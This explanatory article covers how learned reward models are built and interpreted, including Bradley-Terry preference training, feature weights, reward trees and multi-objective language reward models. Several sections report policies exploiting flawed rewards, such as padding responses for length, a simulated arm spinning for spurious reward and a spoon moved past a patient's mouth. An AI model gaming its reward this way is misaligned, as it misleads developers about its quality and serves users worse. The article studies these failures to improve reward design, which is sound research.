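# Interpretability of Learned Reward Models and How to Test It

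## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to interpret one?

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to a behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's reply. Developers train a second model, the policy, to act or write in ways that earn a high score. Researchers first developed this method on video games and simulated robots. It is now a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Interpreting a reward model means finding out what it rewards, in terms that a person can read and check.

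### Why developers learn rewards instead of writing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a reward. In a game, the reward can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no such ready-made reward. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A rough formula is easy to write, but the robot will then maximise that formula, often without doing what anybody wanted.

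Engineers may know what matters in a task without knowing how much each thing matters. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. A written reward needs a number for how much each of these matters. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could choose those numbers with confidence. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

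Their alternative was to learn from demonstrations. An algorithm is given examples of an expert's driving and searches for a reward under which that driving scores higher than the alternatives. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell had studied in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It requires someone who can do the task. People cannot easily demonstrate how a many-jointed robot with a non-human body should move, though they may well recognise a good backflip when they see one.

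To compare two behaviours, a person only has to recognise which is better. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which showed the better behaviour. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and about an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In some domains, people also found it easier to compare two clips than to give one clip an absolute score.

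### From comparisons to a score

With language models, a person compares two responses to the same prompt, and the record of which one they preferred is a preference pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. To make the reward model, the team took a language model and replaced its last layer, which chooses the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still presents a pretrained language model as a simple starting point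 for a reward model.

A rule from the statistics of the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.0)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

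Training adjusts the network so that the choices on record become probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(the preferred response wins)

The loss in the example is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case.

This formula uses only the difference between rewards. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 0.73, so a score of 2.0 alone doesn't show whether a response is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting all rewards so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

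The formula also doesn't include the labeller's reason for choosing A. Rewarding any property that tends to accompany the preferred response will lower the loss, whether or not that property was the reason for the choice. This is the main criticism of ordinary preference training that Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make in *From Constitutions to Control*. They argue that it combines several considerations into one judgement and hides which of them drive the reward. The judgements are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with just under 70% accuracy.

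Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In a simpler variant, Gaebler and colleagues collect several responses to each prompt and train the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward. InstructGPT's training included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model is a stand-in for human judgement and was trained on a limited range of text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different strength of penalty, and asked people to judge the summaries. Past a certain point, optimising the policy more strongly for reward made the summaries worse.

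### What is inside the number

Researchers who interpret neural reward models often refer to two parts of the model, the hidden state and the head, and to the probe, a separate tool they build to study hidden states.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the input at a given layer of the network. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines two reward models whose hidden states each contain 4,096 numbers. In both models, the hidden state at the last word fragment of the response represents the whole text.

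The head is a final layer, usually linear, that turns the last hidden state into the score. A linear head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which Nadaf writes as r = w·h + b.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as wordiness, from hidden states. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) build theirs by subtracting the average hidden state of concise answers from the average for wordy ones. The result is a direction that separates the two.

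It follows that an ordinary reward model with a linear head is already a weighted sum, and anybody who has the file can print out the weights. The trouble is that the 4,096 things being weighted have no names. The user sees a single score at the end, which, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer*, makes it hard to tell what in the response earned it. Much of the work on readable rewards tries to keep the sum and replace its ingredients with ones that mean something to a person:

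reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A feature here is a measured property of the behaviour or response. Its weight is how much the reward changes when the feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Abbeel and Ng's driving reward has this form, with features such as whether the car has just hit another car.

Interpreting such a sum can mean finding out what each feature means or how much it counts, and answering one question doesn't answer the other. Suppose a reward is 0.5 times a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, plus 0.01 times the number of words. Response A has a helpfulness rating of 4 and is 100 words long, so it earns 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. Response B has a rating of only 3 but is 300 words long, so it earns 1.5 + 3.0 = 4.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, B should win about 82% of the time. Although the weight on helpfulness is fifty times the weight on length,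 B scores higher because of its length, since responses differ by hundreds of words but by at most four points of helpfulness. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the units and spread of its feature, and even then, quite different sets of weights may fit the same choices. Knowing a weight exactly also doesn't establish that the "helpfulness" rating measures helpfulness.

Where the features come from affects that last problem. Designers can write them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds a handful to a language model's own representation of the text, including response length, a toxicity score and an indicator of refusal. Gaebler and colleagues split the constitution that Anthropic has published for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept 89 for their experiments and fitted weights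 to rankings from an AI judge. A word count is exact, but a language model has to judge whether each response fits the definition of "excessively harsh", so that measurement can still miss the concept.

Another approach uses datasets in which each response is rated for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a linear layer to predict 19 such ratings from the hidden state, and a second network to combine the predictions into one reward. Each predicted score is named after an item on the rating form, but it measures whatever in the hidden state happened to predict the ratings. A learning algorithm can also find features without naming them. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse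 autoencoder to find the features, then asked GPT-4o to describe each one from the texts that activate it.

### Paying for length under the name of helpfulness

Wang and colleagues illustrate why it is useful to interpret a reward model with a hypothetical response that scores highly, 40% because it is helpful and 60% because it is long. A developer who sees only the total will think the model rewards helpfulness, while the policy will learn to pad its responses.

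Something like this happened in OpenAI's early summarisation work, where labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies converged on the longest length allowed. People preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% once the team controlled for length, so length accounted for less than half of their advantage.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a far larger share. They trained policies on three preference datasets that the field uses for helpfulness. On WebGPT, which contains long answers to open questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) and the reward rose. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of that rise remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half of the rise remained. They then replaced the learned reward with one based only on how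 close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

The language models that judged those comparisons may favour length themselves, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The length-trained policy averaged only 118 tokens, and picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers but a win rate of 48%.

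*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists evidence of a link between reward and length from the first language-model applications up to current systems. But the direction of the link is no longer predictable. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark, on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times as many words. A model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. All five models showed a bias. The oldest was no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary lengths, but it picked the padded correct answer at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove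 the preference for long answers, were biased against length and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Correcting these newer models for a presumed preference for long answers would have made them worse.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give three reasons to examine the reward directly instead of waiting to observe the policy. When a trained policy misbehaves, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to maximise it. A reward can also be inspected before anyone trains a policy on it. Finally, they expect objectives to stay simpler than the strategies that capable systems find for achieving them. This last reason is a conjecture, and a reward model built on a language model with billions of parameters is not obviously simple.

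### Three questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation such as "this model rewards helpfulness" can lack label validity, faithfulness or usefulness. Label validity is how well a factor measures the concept it is named after. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what causes the score. Usefulness is whether knowing the explanation helps a person do something, such as predict the next score or find a fault.

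Suppose a reward model has a factor labelled "helpfulness" that actually measures something close to word count, and this factor determines most of the model's scores. An explanation that attributes the scores to this factor does well on faithfulness because it identifies their true cause, but it fails on label validity because the factor's name is wrong.

The term faithfulness comes from work on explaining language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They advise against asking people to judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also hold that claims that a model is interpretable by design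 need testing like any other. This applies to a reward that is a sum of named parts. Because any explanation leaves something out, they prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than label a method faithful or unfaithful.

Michaud and colleagues show how an explanation can fit the scores and still be unfaithful. They trained a reward model on a small grid world in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, placed at random in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. The learned reward closely matched the true one there, so "it rewards reaching the goal" would have predicted its output very well. They then tested the model on situations they built by hand. The learned reward was close to 1 when the grid had no goal, and close to 0 when there was a goal in each corner and the agent stood on one of them. The model had learned to give a high reward whenever no goal was visible,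 which in the original world happens only when the agent is covering the goal. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even with two goals on the grid. But if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its answer, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Conversely, a complete printout of the head's 4,096 weights is accurate but of little help. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*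 (2017) treats evaluation with people as essential, partly for this reason, while warning that such experiments are hard to design well. It also asks that the test match the claim. For example, if developers offer a readable reward as a tool for auditors, the experiment needs to include auditors.

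## If designers write the features, do the learned weights say what the model values?

Early work on learned rewards used short weighted sums of features that engineers wrote themselves. Many different sets of weights often fit the same data, and the training algorithm picks one of them for reasons unrelated to what anybody values. The weights therefore may not show what matters in the task and how much, even though these rewards look like the easiest to interpret.

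### Linear rewards from demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng wrote their driving reward as R = w·φ, with known features φ and unknown weights w, and assumed that the expert tries to maximise it. The total reward a policy can expect to earn is then also a weighted sum, with the same weights applied to the average amount of each feature the policy accumulates, counting later steps for less. These average amounts are the policy's feature expectations.

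The algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, and adds the new policy to the list. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a small margin.

At that point, some mixture of the policies has almost the same feature expectations as the expert, so it earns almost the same reward under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones. A driver who matches the expert's collisions, speed and lane use does as well as the expert, whether a collision matters ten times as much as lane use or a thousand times. The guarantee doesn't require the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover them. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the weights in each round are the remaining gap between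 the expert's feature expectations and those of a mixture of earlier policies. A large final weight on lane use then means that the earlier policies still didn't match the expert's lane use, not that the expert cares about it most.

Ng and Russell had already described the underlying problem, which they called degeneracy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. They proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for sharp separation comes from the researchers, not the demonstrations.

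### When comparisons determine the weights

Comparisons can supply more information than demonstrations, provided that the pairs vary in the right way. For a linear reward with two features, the difference in reward that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2)

Suppose the features are a correctness rating and length in hundreds of words. In the training data, the length difference is always twice the correctness difference, so a response that is one point more correct is also 200 words longer. The following three sets of weights then fit every training pair equally well:

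| Weights (correctness, length) | Reward difference on a training pair (1, 2) | Reward difference on a new pair (1, −1) | Predicted chance of choosing the more correct response in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| (4, −1) | 2 | 5 | 99% |

One set of weights describes a labeller who cares only about correctness, another describes one who cares only about length, and the third describes one who values correctness and dislikes length. The three sets disagree when one response is more correct but shorter than the other. More training pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them, because every pair constrains the same sum, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.

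Pairs that break the pattern would help determine the weights. If labellers choose the more correct response in pairs like (1, −1) 88% of the time, then w₁ − w₂ = 2, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are (2, 0). In general, the data determine the weights when the feature differences vary in as many independent directions as there are features. Differences in real features rarely keep an exact ratio, so the weights usually have a unique best fit, though it may be very imprecise. If the departures from the two-to-one ratio are half as large, estimating the separate weights equally well takes about four times as many pairs.

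When many sets of weights fit, software still returns only one, and the choice of units can determine which. Training procedures commonly add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If length is measured in words, the smallest weights that fit the training pairs are almost 0 for correctness and 0.01 per word. If length is measured in thousands of words, they are 1.92 for correctness and 0.38 per thousand words. With the same data and penalty, the first set of weights gives the longer response in the new pair a higher reward, while the second gives the more correct response a higher reward. Rescaling all features to the same spread removes the dependence on units, but it also divides the credit equally between two features that move together, and the labeller's choices don't support that division any better.

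The ratio of two weights can reflect what labellers value, but their absolute size also reflects how consistently the labellers chose. If a labeller always picks the response with the higher reward, weights of (2, 0) and (20, 0) predict the same choices. When labellers sometimes make mistakes, the frequency of the mistakes can determine the scale, since larger weights imply more consistent choices. A careless labeller and a careful one with identical values will then produce weights of different sizes.

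Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown about a reward function given unlimited data of each kind. They found that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. If labellers compare every possible pair of behaviour fragments and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. Noiseless comparisons always leave at least the reward's scale undetermined. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, which Skalse and colleagues note that real people are unlikely to match. It also requires comparisons of every kind, which the correctness and length data above do not contain.

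### Different rewards with the same best behaviour

In tasks with several steps, two rewards can look quite different and still make the same behaviour optimal. Potential shaping is a standard way to construct such rewards. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

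The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the γΦ(s′) added at one step offsets the −Φ(s) added at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation, which no action can change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and Skalse and colleagues build on this result.

A robot in a corridor starts three steps from a goal, with γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the three steps towards the goal now earn 1.2, 1.1 and 2.0, and standing still at the start earns 0.3 each time. A robot that walks straight to the goal earns a discounted total of 3.81 instead of 0.81, and one that never moves earns 3 instead of 0. Every total rises by 3, so the best behaviour is unchanged, although somebody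 reading the new reward might conclude that it encourages the robot to stand still.

The same ambiguity affects feature weights. If designers include both "reached the goal" and a suitably discounted measure of progress towards it, an optimal expert behaves identically whether the weight on progress is 0 or 1. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons of full episodes from a common starting point can therefore show whether the expert values progress for its own sake. Comparisons of shorter fragments can, because the fragments may end at different distances from the goal.

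This ambiguity matters if somebody wants to read the reward or use it in another environment, but not if the only aim is to find a good policy for the same environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each outcome average 1, as do rewards of 2 for X and 0 for Y, so an expert would act identically under both. If X happens nine times out of ten in a new environment, the averages become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a reward may depend on an action's outcome, demonstrations from one environment place essentially no constraint on the average reward for actions whose outcome probabilities differ in another. They suggest collecting data from several environments, which would reduce the ambiguity in demonstrations as the unusual pair (1, −1) did in comparisons.

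### Missing features and distractors

So far, the features have included everything that mattered to the labeller. Suppose the labeller in the correctness and length example cares only about correctness, with true weights of (2, 0), but the designers leave correctness out of the features. The best weight on length is then 1, because length varies with correctness in every training pair. This time only one weight fits best, and the model predicts the training choices perfectly, but the weight is on a feature the labeller doesn't care about. If the designers include both features, length is a distractor, a feature that plays no part in the labeller's choices but varies along with one that does.

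In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied both problems in simulated robots. Each task had a true reward, which they used to label pairs of behaviours without error. They generated 324 behaviours by mixing an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, which gave 52,326 training pairs. Their reward model was a small neural network over named inputs, such as joint angles and the position of a spoon, so it had no single weight for each input. But they could calculate how much the model's reward changed when an input rose slightly, which is the local equivalent of a weight.

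They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (bring a fingertip to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a patient's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

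Poor training of the policies can't explain these failures. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy trained on it a higher score than the successful policy. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6.

The Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network's inputs also included joint speed. Speed had a weak positive correlation with reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. Spinning took the joints to speeds far outside the training data, where even this small slope produced a large learned reward. A feature that seems minor, judging by its weight and its spread in the training data, can therefore dominate the reward after a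 policy has learned to exploit it.

Removing the distractors greatly improved results in Reacher, almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in Feeding, where the main problem was with a relevant feature, the distance between spoon and mouth. The true reward falls as this distance grows. The network received the distance as signed coordinates, and almost all the training behaviours approached the patient from the front. The network learned to reward movement in one direction along one coordinate, so the robot received even more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A designer could have prevented this particular mistake by supplying the distance without a sign.

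The scratching task gives more direct evidence that designers can help by writing better features. To scratch, the robot must touch the right spot, move far enough from the last point of contact and avoid pressing too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to recognise a scratch, but more data, a larger network and the removal of distractors still did not produce a policy that scratched the itch. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one feature that indicated whether the robot had scratched.

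They also tested a missing feature by hiding all information about the food from the reward model in Feeding. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The learned reward depended more strongly on the spoon's position, and also on a joint angle and two motor commands that didn't affect the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was a problem only for learning the reward. Abbeel and Ng guarantee, in their own setting, that the performance lost to incomplete features is at most proportional to the largest reward the features fail to capture. This is reassuring when the omission is minor, but the food was central to the Feeding task.

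High accuracy on unseen pairs does little to rule out these problems when the pairs come from the same source as the training data. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Larger datasets helped in some tasks. In Feeding, success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326, while scratching hardly improved. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run forwards, the two larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, an input the network received.

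*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats such errors as causal confusion that arises while learning a reward. "Offline" means learning from a fixed dataset, which Tien and colleagues also mainly used. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes could let a labeller see a spinning arm early on, and the work on reward trees provides some evidence that this helps.

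### Reward trees

A linear reward gives each unit of a feature the same value everywhere, which describes many tasks poorly. Downward speed, for example, matters much more when a spacecraft is about to land than when it is high above the ground. A decision tree can express this difference and still be readable. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is below some threshold, and assigns a fixed reward to each leaf, the end point of a path through the tests.

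In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned such trees from comparisons. Designers supply the variables, and the algorithm chooses the tree's questions about them. It first uses the comparisons to estimate an overall score for each behaviour. It then divides each score evenly among the behaviour's steps and sets each leaf's reward to the average score of the steps that fall into it. Suppose two behaviours last ten steps each and have scores of 10 and 0, so each step scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the first spends eight steps in a leaf and the second spends two, the leaf's reward is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8.

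The algorithm grows the tree by trying every available threshold on every variable and adding the question that most reduces the variation within leaves. When the tree reaches a maximum size, the algorithm removes questions one at a time and keeps the version that best balances fitting the comparisons with having few leaves.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons per task, which take a person roughly an hour to make. When a program labelled the pairs using the true reward, the resulting policies matched a conventionally trained policy on two tasks and did slightly worse on the other two. They then collected comparisons from 62 people. These worked nearly as well as the program's labels for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed for a maze called FoodLava and for RoboCar, in which a car must drive to a goal.

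The first two questions in the RoboCar tree sensibly give the highest reward for being very close to the goal, but the later ones penalise the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and reward it for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most successful examples it drove straight ahead to a goal on that side. Staying in the corridor was therefore common in good behaviour, so the averaging step gave it credit. Policies trained on this tree sometimes drove straight ahead when the goal was behind them.

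Tien and colleagues found this same kind of error in neural networks. The tree did not prevent the error, but it made the error visible as a rule with a named variable and a threshold. Bewley and Lecue already knew that the policy had failed when they looked for the cause, so the example shows that a tree can help experts explain a known fault. Studies with human readers would have to test whether other people could find such faults unprompted.

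Bewley and Lecue also collected comparisons from one person while the policy was still learning. In the spacecraft task, the first tree rewarded low altitude regardless of speed, and the policy crashed the spacecraft. They repeated the experiment with the same number of comparisons spread over more of training. The new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the landings became softer. Results in the maze task also improved. These were single runs with one participant, but they support the idea that the labeller has to see new behaviour before the reward can account for it.

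In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), a follow-up on simulated aircraft manoeuvres, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues chose each new question in the tree by how many more comparisons the tree would then predict correctly. This rule improved most of their measures. The trees had about 20 leaves and were broadly competitive with neural networks. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that the rule consistently improved the learned rewards and the policies.

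### Soft trees and hard trees

These trees depend on a short list of meaningful variables. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) wanted a tree that could also learn from images. They replaced each yes-or-no question with a small learned function that sends an input left with some probability and right otherwise. The reward is an average over the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Because this average changes smoothly, they could train the whole tree at once on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

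The smooth version is a soft tree, which designers can make hard after training by using only the most probable leaf. Suppose a tree has two leaves with rewards of 1 and 0, and an input goes to the first with probability 0.6. The soft reward is 0.6 and the hard reward is 1. A person can trace the hard reward to one path through the tree, whereas the soft reward combines every path. But if the probability of the first leaf falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the hard reward drops from 1 to 0, while the soft reward falls by only 0.02. Small improvements in behaviour also often leave the hard reward unchanged, which gives the policy less guidance.

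Kalra and Brown began with CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole while staying on a short track. Their training data came from random behaviour, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track. The learned tree had only three internal nodes, and plots of how each one divided the inputs showed that they depended mostly on the pole's angle and that none had learned the limits of the track. The resulting policies still scored close to the maximum of 200 under normal conditions. When the cart started at the edge of the track, their average score fell to about 8, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. A neural network reward had the same fault, with an average score of about 21, but finding it required training and testing a policy.

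This is one of the clearest successes for a readable reward. The tree revealed a fault that did not show in the policy's normal performance, and a separate test confirmed it. But the task has only two input variables, and the researchers knew which one the tree should have used.

They then moved to images. In one set of tasks, an agent moves over a grid of handwritten digits, and each square's true reward is the value of its digit. In another, the agent plays the Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider. For the Atari games, they also tried a penalty that encouraged each node to send inputs left and right equally often, because some leaves went unused without it.

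| Task and measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average score out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0–3, share of the best possible return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9, share of the best possible return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout, average of the middle half of results | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Breakout with the penalty | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
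| Beam Rider, average of the middle half of results | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |
| Beam Rider with the penalty | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

Making the tree hard did not reduce performance in CartPole and reduced it by a few percentage points on the digits. The drop was usually larger in the Atari games, although the hard tree did slightly better in Breakout without the penalty. Atari results varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. In both games, even the best tree fell well short of the neural network by this measure. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse for complex tasks, changing too rarely to guide learning.

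The trees also became harder to read. For the digits 0 to 3, maps of the pixels that influenced each node showed recognisable parts of the numerals. The tree for ten digits was deeper, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to say exactly how it sorted them. For the Atari games, they ranked screens by how strongly a node sent them left and compared the two extremes. They inferred that the Breakout tree rewarded screens where bricks were gone, rather than the act of hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, one node gave a low reward to screens with a yellow flash, which appears both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life.

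A person came up with the names "missing bricks" and "yellow flash" after looking at examples. No designer wrote them as features, so they need the same checks as any other label. The Beam Rider policies hid at the side of the screen and never fired, which fits the interpretation. But policies trained on the neural network's reward did the same, so the behaviour alone doesn't establish that the flash was the cause.

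### Simplifying a reward without changing the best behaviour

Kalra and Brown describe a tension between detailed rewards, which help a policy learn, and simple ones, which people can read. Potential shaping might resolve this tension. If many rewards have the same optimal policies, a developer could train on a detailed one and inspect a simple one.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried this by searching for the function Φ that makes a given reward as simple as possible. One of their two definitions of simplicity favours rewards that are close to zero on most steps, and the other favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. In the corridor, a search using the first definition should remove the rewards for each step and for standing still, leaving only the reward of 1 at the goal. The method only needs to query the reward,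 so it also works for neural networks. It can also be used before other ways of examining a reward, such as the method in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024), which compares a behaviour and its reward with an altered version and its reward.

Jenner and Gleave first used potential shaping to disguise simple rewards on a ten-by-ten grid, which made some of them look completely random. Their method recovered something close to the original in each case, whether the original rewarded only the goal or a particular path towards it.

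Rewards learned from data were much less tidy. On the grid, rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Results were better in a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, but some noise remained. When they disguised the true reward of that task by hand, the method removed the disguise in most cases, so they conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned rewards. The method is therefore useful for diagnosis even when the result is hard to read, because potential shaping can't account for whatever remains.

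How a reward is simplified depends on how someone defines "simple". Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several versions, since a reward may be easy to understand for different reasons. They also warn that equivalence applies only to the best possible policy. Training often doesn't reach that policy, and shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so a policy trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the version people inspected.

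The method helps little when a chatbot receives one score for a complete response. With a single step, potential shaping can only add or subtract a constant for each prompt, and that constant already cancels out when responses to the same prompt are compared. Correlated, missing and badly defined features remain a problem, and the features are qualities such as helpfulness, which are much harder to measure than the position of a spoon.

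## How are language reward models built from named qualities?

To build an interpretable reward for a chatbot, designers need a model that scores responses on qualities such as helpfulness, and a rule for combining the scores. Wang and colleagues supplied both in ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 predicted ratings. Its formula is short, but its weights are easy to misread.

### Nineteen ratings from one hidden state

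ArmoRM starts from an ordinary reward model, a version of the language model Llama-3 8B that had already learned from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues kept everything below the head, which they call the backbone, and froze it, so their own training never changed the hidden states. They then fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs. Each output applies its own list of weights to the last hidden state h to predict one rating:

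r_i = w_i · h(prompt, response)

They used ratings because preference pairs discard information. For example, two responses rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two rated 2 and 3. The ratings come from eight datasets, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Examples | Ratings that ArmoRM predicts |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
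| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Whether the response is safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |

The eighth dataset contains 2,400 mathematics examples and shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following rating.

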